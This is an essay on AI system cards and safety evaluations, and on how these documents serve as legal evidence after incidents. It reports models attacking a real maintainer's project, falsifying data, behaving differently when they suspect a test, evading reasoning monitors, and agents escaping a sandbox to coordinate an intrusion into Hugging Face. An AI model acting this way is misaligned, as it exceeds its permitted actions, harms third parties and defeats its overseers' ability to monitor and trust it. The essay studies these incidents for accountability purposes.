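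OpenAI did include an early version of this finding in the Astra card. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether the internet was off limits, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Anyone forecasting Astra's behavior would therefore have to specify how clearly its users write their instructions.

The zeros in the table don't all support the same forecast either. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 did the times it stopped. GPT-5.5 is therefore likely to misbehave more often where attacking is easier, despite its perfect score.

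By September, Anthropic had changed its conclusion. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its estimate in response to events. But it doesn't attach a probability to either "low" or "very low", so it is hard to say how many more incidents would change the rating again.

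### When a model recognizes a test

A test can overstate a model's danger if the model thinks it is in a simulation, because it may then do things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. If the model instead suspects that researchers are checking its conduct, it may behave unusually well, and the test will understate the danger.

The second kind of suspicion makes the most encouraging results in the table hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or recognition of tests explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

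Outside testers of Astra had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, about one two-hundredth of the rate for Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

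A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior. OpenAI tried to check this by dropping every Codex task in which either model's reasoning showed suspicion, and Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53% to 57%. This is reassuring about suspicion that the model puts into words, but the check can't detect unspoken suspicion, which may be common. When researchers asked Mythos 5 what the hacking challenges were for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though it had brought this up on its own in only 2% of runs. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models can tell tests from real use when prompted.

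More realistic tests help. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. It did so in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of standard alignment tests, and in 0.12% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. But ordinary conversations rarely contain the temptations that alignment tests are designed to create, so for now it is difficult to build a test that is both as convincing as a replayed conversation and as demanding as an alignment test.

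Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model took the test for a simulation. A model may also think it is being tested after release, so that belief is a weak excuse. During the July incident, Mythos 5 stated that the people it was attacking were simulated, but they were real. Models also sometimes suspect a test during ordinary work, as they did in 0.76% of OpenAI's real Codex sessions. Good behavior in a suspected test deserves less weight, since the model will usually have no such suspicion after release.

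### When the measured sign comes apart from the behavior

Some tests measure a proxy for the behavior. Asking a model whether it would be wrong to attack a stranger's project is easier and safer than giving it the opportunity to attack one. The institute's study shows how misleading the answer can be.

Agents on long tasks periodically write a summary of their work and continue from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the internet was real. From each version, they either let the model carry on, with simulated responses to its commands, or asked it about the situation. They ran the continuation 25 times for each of nine amounts of added information, from none to all 16 pieces.

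After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued an attack that, when asked, they said would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers. A developer who had relied on Mythos 5's answers would have predicted the opposite of what it did. All the scenarios involved hacking challenges, so the study can't show how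 wide the gap is in, say, medical or office work.

The model's reasons were also poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one too. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the task continue. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, and so also rewarded convenient conclusions, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

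Developers also use a model's written reasoning as a stand-in for what the model is doing, and either read it themselves or have another model read it. Of the runs in which models attacked, 11% to 57% contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model. A monitor that flagged only runs with such reasoning would have missed at least 43% of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues add that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged a similar incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

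Training can widen this gap by accident. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In both cases, the developer would see fewer shortcuts discussed in the reasoning. A system card that reported only this decline would lead readers to expect a more honest model, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before.

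Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra became better at controlling its reasoning as training went on. It can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the misbehavior it can conceal is mainly the kind simple enough to need no written reasoning. That limit will be less reassuring if future models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

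### Evidence from inside the model

There are at least two explanations for the newer Claude models' better behavior. They may have learned to leave strangers alone or to spot tests. Both explanations fit every test the models recognized, but they predict different behavior in a real situation that doesn't look like a test. This is the main reason some researchers want evidence about what happens inside a model, in addition to what it does and writes.

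*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a translation program that turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English doesn't reveal the doctor's sex, but Spanish grammar requires a masculine or feminine form. The program used the masculine, perhaps because it associates doctors with men.

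Suppose researchers find a neuron (one of the program's internal units) that switches on whenever the program chooses the masculine. Suppose also that in the training data every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would make the program biased, or to men, in which case the program is only applying grammar. Both explanations predict the same activity and the same translation for any sentence like those in the training data.

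The two explanations make different predictions only for new inputs. For a sentence about a doctor who is plainly a woman, the first predicts that the neuron will switch on and the second that it will stay off. For a male nurse, the predictions are reversed. After finding the neuron, the researchers still had to test unfamiliar sentences, but they had a good idea of which ones to test. Lee and colleagues hope that this could work even for problems nobody has thought of. For example, if a program didn't represent profession and sex separately, researchers could suspect trouble with female doctors before seeing any mistranslations.

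This would be a real advance for system cards, because testers could look for novel behavior without having to guess where it might appear. The available methods are not yet good enough. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's insides should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they find that none of four common families of methods clearly meets all three standards. They rate probes, small programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity, as reproducible and possibly falsifiable and predictive. They find that maps of which words a model attends to fail all three standards.

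Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many separate features, but the features they find can depend on the data used. In one case that Lee and colleagues cite, researchers studying chat conversations found a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. A developer who monitored that feature could miss refusals when the kind of input changed, which is when a forecast is most needed.

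Some developers have nevertheless used internal evidence in system cards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported internal patterns related to the idea that a scenario was fake or a test. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model voiced such suspicions less often and in some cases misbehaved more. This evidence, which no ordinary behavioral test could have provided, suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests. The size of that effect is harder to determine because, as Lee and colleagues point out, interfering with one feature often affects several behaviors. The suppression may also have reduced a general wariness that would have been useful in real situations.

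In the Astra card, OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring internal activity, in case written reasoning becomes less informative. It compares Astra with Sol based on what the two models did and wrote during tests.

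## What published documents contain and leave out

OpenAI's card for Astra at least gives critics figures to argue about. Most models come with far less documentation than that.

### Blank sections

Developers share models on Hugging Face, a website where each model's page can include a card. In October 2022, the site held 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (about 43%) had cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used keyword searches to see which standard sections developers had filled in on those cards.

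| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A training section helps someone who wants to adapt the model, but anyone who wants to challenge the model or forecast its behavior needs the evaluation and limitations sections, which most developers left blank. The researchers' software found performance figures in only 26.9% of the filled-in evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Those figures were mostly averages over a whole test set, so a claimant couldn't have learned from them how often a model failed people like her, nor an official in which conditions it failed.

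Writing a model card doesn't take long. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, at about 40 minutes each, and downloads of those models rose moderately compared with similar ones. Testing a model takes much longer, and a developer who hasn't done it has nothing to put in the evaluation section. Model-building tools automatically generated about 85% of the environmental sections. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets, but without automation these sections would probably have been left blank.

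A later sample of 100 Hugging Face cards had the same bias toward technical detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. An adviser trying to show that an agency ignored the developer's advice may therefore have trouble finding that advice.

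### Safety claims without tests

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. By January 2026, 498 of them had a card and 376 had fields about safety. A search for safety terms based on a US government list found that 256 models' documents mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers and 183 mentioned harmful bias.

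Chae and colleagues report that the safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw or what sort of pressure breaks the safeguards. This harms prediction most, because such a disclaimer is true of practically every language model and no later event could refute it. It also gives a challenger little help, because the developer can cite the disclaimer as proof that it gave a warning.

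Developers often train a model on another model's outputs, but they rarely disclose this in any standard way. If a model learned when to refuse requests by imitating another model, it may well share that model's known weaknesses, and a forecaster who doesn't know about the connection won't think to check for them.

The most damaging gap for contestability is in the rules on use. Chae and colleagues counted acceptable use policies for only 106 of the 500 models (21.2%). Without such a policy, it is harder to show that an agency used a model for something its developer had ruled out. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the models' cards and licenses don't refer to it. Also, 61.4% of the 500 models have permissive open-source licenses, which grant such broad rights that a separate use policy may not be binding.

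In this sample, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a model's documentation contained. Users apparently didn't demand better documents for the models they relied on most. Liang and colleagues had found fuller cards among the top 100 models, but they were comparing those with tens of thousands of obscure ones, so both results can be right. The developer mattered more than downloads, with Meta and Google using more of these terms than Alibaba did for Qwen. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a long disclaimer would score well.

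### Scores for models and companies

The best-known transparency index scores whole companies. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 developers. Their average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Part of the drop may be due to stricter requirements for several of the index's 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

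All 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about their models' effects on society, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. This is a serious gap for anyone bringing a collective challenge, because they need to know how many other people a system has harmed. xAI, which develops Grok, and Midjourney, an image company, scored 14 points each. Neither had published anything about its training data, the risks of its models or what it did to reduce those risks.

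Mamirov and colleagues had three language models read public documents on 50 AI models and vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, mentioned or absent, at a total cost of less than $3. Safety tests and severe risks carry 45 of the 100 points. xAI scored about 80%. Together, the 50 models lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200), followed by hallucinations, or confident false statements (124), and child safety (116). These gaps mainly affect prediction, since a reader can't forecast how often a model will deceive its users if the developer hasn't reported testing for it.

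Differences in timing and weighting may explain part of the gap between xAI's scores of 14 and 80. Wan and colleagues settled their scores before October 2025, while the *Atlas* covers xAI's later documents on Grok 4.1, and the two projects give weight to different things. But Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) write in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that the more recent Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any extensive card, so the three language models probably scored xAI too high. The *Atlas* also says its scheme has 23 subsections when its table lists 36, which is another reason to treat its scores with some caution.

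A German scoring scheme is limited in a different way because it doesn't cover test results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the public sector, scored 39 models out of 42 points on 21 questions about their documentation. The scores ranged from 18 to 38 and averaged 26.9. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) lists the seven areas that the questions cover, including a model's architecture, training data, energy use and intended deployment. An agency could choose the top model, Apertus 70B, knowing a good deal about how its developers made it but not how often it would misjudge a claim.

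### What outside readers feared

These surveys measure whether documents contain information. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) examined whether the information was useful to people who act on behalf of the public. Between July and October 2023, they interviewed 13 people from civil society organizations and 6 legal experts. During a one-hour interview, each participant looked through a real document, such as a Google model card or Meta's system card for Instagram's feed.

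The participants thought such documents were worth having, but many said the documents treated the people a system affects as secondary. One objected that a card for face recognition "divorces the conversation from the uses of the model", where the harm happens. Another feared that reporting accuracy for each group would make accuracy look like the only issue, saying "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." This is a limit of disaggregated evaluation. Even if a welfare agency's software had identical error rates for every group, claimants might still object to how closely the agency watches them.

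Participants also suspected companies of publishing documents only about their most presentable models. The person reading the Instagram card wanted to see all the rules for choosing posts, because companies usually pick a harmless rule as the example. Some blamed company lawyers, who worry that admitting to a known harm creates liability.

Several people doubted that transparency changes much. One researcher said everyone can agree to ask for it because it annoys people least and demands least of companies. A lawyer who read the notes on a program for detecting emotion in text thought the listed limitations were so serious that the company shouldn't have been selling it. Others noticed that instructions in the documents to make responsible choices shift the blame onto users, as a general disclaimer does.

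The sample was 19 people, 16 of them in the United States, which is too narrow to establish how common these views are. Some people refused to take part because the researchers worked for Microsoft at the time, so those interviewed may be less critical of the industry than civil society as a whole. The interviews also predate the very long system cards, but longer documents wouldn't resolve most of the complaints. A 200-page card can cover many safety tests and still contain nothing about what happens to a person whom an agency's software has flagged.

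### A card for one narrow task

A model card that OpenAI published on November 16, 2026 is some evidence against the suspicion that companies show only their successes. It covers a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Online platforms can recognize known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to catch new ones. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), such classifiers were already in wide use, but this was the first with a model card. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch.

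The card reports results by age, race and sex, and some of them are bad. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Out of 1,000 such images in each group, it would miss 387 in the first and between 97 and 155 in the others. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, and four co-authors draw attention to this gap in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). They give OpenAI credit for revealing it and expect the company to investigate the cause and show improvement. (One co-author, Camille François, is at ROOST.)

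The figure is useful for both purposes. Child protection groups can use it to press OpenAI for a better classifier on behalf of children who can't do so themselves. A platform can use it to estimate what it will miss, if its images resemble the test images, which came from past cases held by a US child protection center. *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an earlier Tech Policy Press article, describes what a safety team can do once it knows where a classifier is weak, such as sending more of the kinds of images it handles poorly to human reviewers.

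OpenAI's card also covers precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse. Precision falls when abuse is rarer on a platform than in the test set. As an invented example, suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. In a test set of 5,000 of each, it flags 4,250 abuse images and five innocent ones, a precision of 99.9%. If a platform then receives 10 million images, of which 100 show abuse, the classifier flags 85 of those and about 10,000 innocent ones, a precision below 1%. A platform that read only the test result would hire far too few reviewers.

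The card also has gaps. OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video, and the racial categories are American administrative ones, which describe a child's appearance poorly. Nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better or worse, because their developers publish no cards. Because OpenAI disclosed a weakness, it is for now the only company critics can hold to account for one, which may discourage others from doing the same.

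### Why one card can't do this for a general-purpose model

This classifier answers one question, and reviewers can usually agree on the right answer, so a developer can count its errors and compare them across a short list of groups. A general-purpose model has no single task on which to count errors. When someone asks it to improve a job application or comment on a quarrel, reasonable people may disagree about whether its answer was a failure.

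Even where they agree, the number of conditions quickly becomes unmanageable. Fifty tasks in 20 languages for ten groups of users make 10,000 combinations. To get about the same precision as in the earlier example of group B, the developer would need 1,000 trials of each, or 10 million in total. It would have to repeat many of them whenever it changed the model or its standing instructions. Developers therefore test a small fraction of these combinations, choosing the ones that worry them most.

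A card for one *use* of the model is more feasible. If a benefits agency used a general-purpose model to score claims, somebody could test it on that task alone and report the same four error rates as for any other fraud software. The model's developer can't easily do this for thousands of customers, so the agency or its vendor would have to, and they may have little reason to do it voluntarily.

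### Comparing one developer with another

Each developer chooses its own tests, so two detailed cards may have little in common. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards and supporting documents, about 476,000 words in all, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Developers ran different tests, or ran the same test with different tools, different subsets of the questions or a different amount of reasoning. On several familiar benchmarks, the best models all score close to full marks, so small differences in the scores mean little. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful findings about each model onto something the size of a trading card, which would be easier to read but couldn't make results from different tests comparable.

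Companies can use the same term for different measures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) audited what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about how well others can monitor their models' written reasoning. All three now report some version of "uplift", roughly how much better a monitor detects misbehavior when it can also read the reasoning. But Anthropic defines and measures uplift and related concepts differently, which makes comparison hard. Someone deciding which company's agent to trust could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in safety.

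Outside tests that give every model the same tasks under the same rules avoid this. The UK AI Security Institute ran its simulated hacking challenges this way on eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In their own cards, OpenAI had compared Astra with Sol, and Anthropic had compared Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, so neither comparison could help a customer choose between the two companies.

The institute's results also varied widely between one company's models, from 60% of runs for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1. A score for a whole company, like those in the Stanford index, is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Outside tests also help challengers, who can cite a figure the developer didn't produce.

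A test built around hacking may not predict other kinds of misbehavior well, so readers need several outside tests. Outside testers also can't supply what only the developer knows, such as the contents of the training data or how people use the product.

### A different document for each reader

If a claimant and a national official need different information, the obvious solution is to write a separate document for each. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make this case in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, drawing on their experience of corporate reporting on climate change and human rights. Investors want to know about a company's finances, governments about effects on society and the economy, civil society groups about effects on people, and researchers about safety and security. Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that a single report can satisfy them all. Partnership on AI, which has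 drafted disclosure recommendations of this kind, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope. Their argument doesn't depend on these ties, though, because hardly any benefits claimant will read a 200-page card to find the paragraph that concerns her.

The objection to separate reports is that the developer would decide what each audience sees. A company could tell investors that its fraud software flags few honest people overall, tell engineers about the high error rate for group B, and tell claimants only how to appeal. Each document might be accurate, but the claimants in group B, who have the most reason to complain, would not learn about the error rate from theirs. The civil society participants already suspected companies of choosing which models to document, and separate reports would also let companies choose what to tell each reader.

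Allison-Hope and Wallace would answer with rules borrowed from financial reporting. Companies would have to disclose anything whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions, using the same methods and formats every year. Leaving group B's error rate out of the claimants' version would break these rules. In finance, however, auditors and regulators can check what a company chose to omit. Stanford HAI found that AI companies' transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, so the objection remains strong until someone enforces such rules.

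Publishing the full record alongside the shorter versions would let outsiders check one against the other. This could also reveal honest mistakes. For example, only readers with the full text of Anthropic's June system card could see that its summary and body gave different ratings of alignment risk.

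## Foreseeability: safety documents as legal evidence

When a developer writes down what its model might do, the document is also a dated record of what the developer knew. If the model later causes harm, lawyers can use that record to argue that the developer should have prevented the harm. People can then use a document written to predict the model's behavior to contest the developer's conduct, whether or not the developer intended that use.

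### What a defendant should have anticipated

Such disputes often depend on foreseeability, or whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. A person who sues for negligence must generally show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took too little care and so caused her loss. Courts rarely blame anyone for failing to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would have expected.

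In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A defendant should take a precaution costing *B* if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm without the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a better-isolated test environment would cost a developer $2 million, and without it there is a 5% chance that agents will escape and do $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should pay for the isolation. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $1 million, and the developer could reasonably decline.

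Courts seldom have figures like these, but a candid risk assessment might contain the 5%. The assessment would have to predate the harm, or at least describe something the developer should already have known. If a company first discovers a fault in September, the discovery may show what a proper check in July would have found, but it doesn't prove that the company knew of the fault in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

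In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skill and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure it accurately. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

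METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*, METR believes the agents communicated because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. The UK institute's simulated hacking challenges put models in a similar position, since each had already failed several times.

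OpenAI's system cards were of limited use for predicting the attack. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a card, but another was still unreleased. A card also mostly helps readers judge a model as customers will use it, with safeguards in place. Anyone trying to foresee the attack would have needed a document about OpenAI's testing, including how often agents had left the test environment before and how quickly anyone noticed.

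### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

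The second main accusation is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models under strict control. Much of the evidence for both accusations comes from OpenAI itself.

| What OpenAI told others | What California uses it to argue |
|---|---|
| Public warnings, over nearly a decade, about cyberattacks using AI | OpenAI knew about this kind of danger |
| Assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments | OpenAI misled customers and the public |
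| Its internal policies | OpenAI did not follow its own rules |
| Its account of learning about the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps |
| Its admission to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The attack was not an isolated incident, and the danger continues |
| Blog posts and redacted messages, sent in reply to subpoenas | OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation |

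The state describes these statements in general terms in the complaint's introduction and doesn't name a particular system card. One warning of this kind is a forecast that OpenAI published in December 2025, reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The scores of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. The company expected the trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "high" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks.

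A warning like this is more damaging when combined with the assurances. If OpenAI's monitoring was as good as the company told the public, OpenAI should have seen agents escaping in the weeks before the attack. If it saw nothing, the assurances look misleading. OpenAI might answer that it promised good monitoring, not perfect monitoring, so a lot may depend on the exact wording of the assurances.

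Foreseeability matters differently to the state's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community at large. The defendant's knowledge can matter a great deal to this kind of claim. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against lead paint makers who had promoted their paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The second claim, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, includes the misleading statements. California could win on this point by showing that the statements were likely to deceive people, even if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

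OpenAI replied that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Its statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), lists a technical report, an independent report it commissioned, notices to affected organizations and stronger safeguards. The company also objected that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

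That last point is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it may hurt OpenAI on foreseeability. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody could have expected it. It could still argue that it took as much care as its competitors. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though they can also find a whole industry careless.

The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. California wants an injunction, repayment and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*; Smalley). The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 incidents would bring it to $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI, while counting each of a million misled customers would bring it to $2.5 billion. The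 News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a week after the filing that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter.

OpenAI also faces a challenge from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued it in September under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit relies on another California law, in effect since January, that stops developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law still lets developers present evidence about foreseeability, so without the autonomy defense they have more reason to argue that they could not have expected what their agents did.

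### Unpredictable models and a predictable attack

California appears to contradict itself. It argues that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and, a paragraph later, that the attack was the "predictable result" of OpenAI's internal culture. OpenAI could argue that no one can foresee what an unpredictable model will do.

Both statements can be true. Suppose a hacking agent has a 0.5% chance of escaping onto somebody else's computer in each test. Nobody can predict which test it will escape from, whose computer it will reach or what it will do there. But over 1,000 independent tests, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or more than 99%. A developer that knows this can foresee an escape without being able to predict any particular one.

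Negligence law has long made the same distinction. In 1983 the California Supreme Court considered the case of Charles Bigbee, who was in a phone booth beside a Los Angeles street when a car left the road and hit it. He saw the car coming but couldn't open the door in time. The court held that the companies responsible for the booth needed to foresee only the general character of the harm, not exactly how it would happen, and left it to a jury to decide whether they should have foreseen it. A car had already struck an earlier booth at the same spot, which was evidence that the harm was foreseeable. California hopes to use the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environment as similar evidence.

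Unpredictability can even strengthen the case for precautions. People keep tigers in strong cages because they can't tell when a tiger will attack or whom. If OpenAI knew that its models sometimes took destructive actions for reasons it didn't fully understand, it had a reason to rely less on their good behavior and more on containment.

The remaining difficulty is how broadly to describe the harm. Every developer can foresee that something will go wrong with an AI, so a court that accepted so vague a description would make developers liable for almost anything. But nobody could have foreseen that about 700 agents would coordinate an attack on Hugging Face in July. California needs a description between these, such as agents with hacking skills and reduced safeguards reaching outside systems during a test. OpenAI would presumably prefer a narrower one that included the coordination between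 hundreds of agents, which was more surprising.

California's description seems fairer, based on what is public so far. The harm to Hugging Face was an unauthorized intrusion, which is what a hacking test produces when the agents aren't contained, and a single agent could have caused one. But the most important evidence would be what OpenAI had noticed by early July. Some of the more than 80 losses of control may have been discovered only afterwards. Those would be weak evidence of what the company actually knew, though they could still matter if better monitoring would have found them in time.

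The GPT-5.6 system card could help both sides in such an argument. California could cite the card's warning that the model tended to go beyond what users wanted, and OpenAI could cite the card's report that no end-to-end attacks on hardened targets succeeded in testing. Unlike readers of the card, a court can order OpenAI to hand over the underlying tests.

### When a product does not do what its maker claimed

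Most people harmed by an AI system will never be in a case about escaped agents. Raji and colleagues argue in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" that when a product fails in an ordinary way, challengers can already contest deceptive claims, sue for breach of warranty or use product liability law. None of these requires a new AI law or agreement on what makes an algorithm fair.

If a vendor advertises that its fraud-detection software wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants, and the real figure is 12%, a consumer protection agency can treat the advertisement as deceptive. The benefits agency that bought the software can sue for breach of warranty if the vendor promised the 5% figure in the contract. Both cases rely on documentation to show what the vendor claimed and what it knew at the time. Disclosing the 12% in a model card would protect the vendor from a charge of deception, but it might also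 lose the vendor the sale.

The claimant is in a weaker position. She bought nothing, so a warranty usually doesn't cover her. American product liability law mainly compensates people for injury and damaged property, and she has lost only money. In a law review article on negligence and foundation models, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover some economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a person committing serious wrongdoing would. Ramakrishnan also proposes letting claimants take such cases to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. They would then depend less on the developer's documents, which can be very hard to get.

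Plaintiffs have begun to sue over general-purpose chatbots under existing law. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. In July a business owner sued OpenAI over confidentiality agreements he had prepared with ChatGPT's help, alleging that the company had misrepresented the reliability of ChatGPT's legal advice (Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026). Kentucky has accused Character.AI, a chatbot company, of falsely presenting its service as safe for minors (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*).

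It is uncertain how well product liability will fit chatbots. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out that courts developed it for physical goods, while a chatbot's output changes with every conversation. Investigators can examine a car's faulty brakes after a crash, but a model may not repeat the answer that did the harm. Deception claims avoid much of this problem because the advertisement or system card stays the same, and anyone can compare it with test results.

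The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices to investigate AI companies. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic expected the inquiry might force it to change how its models are designed (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

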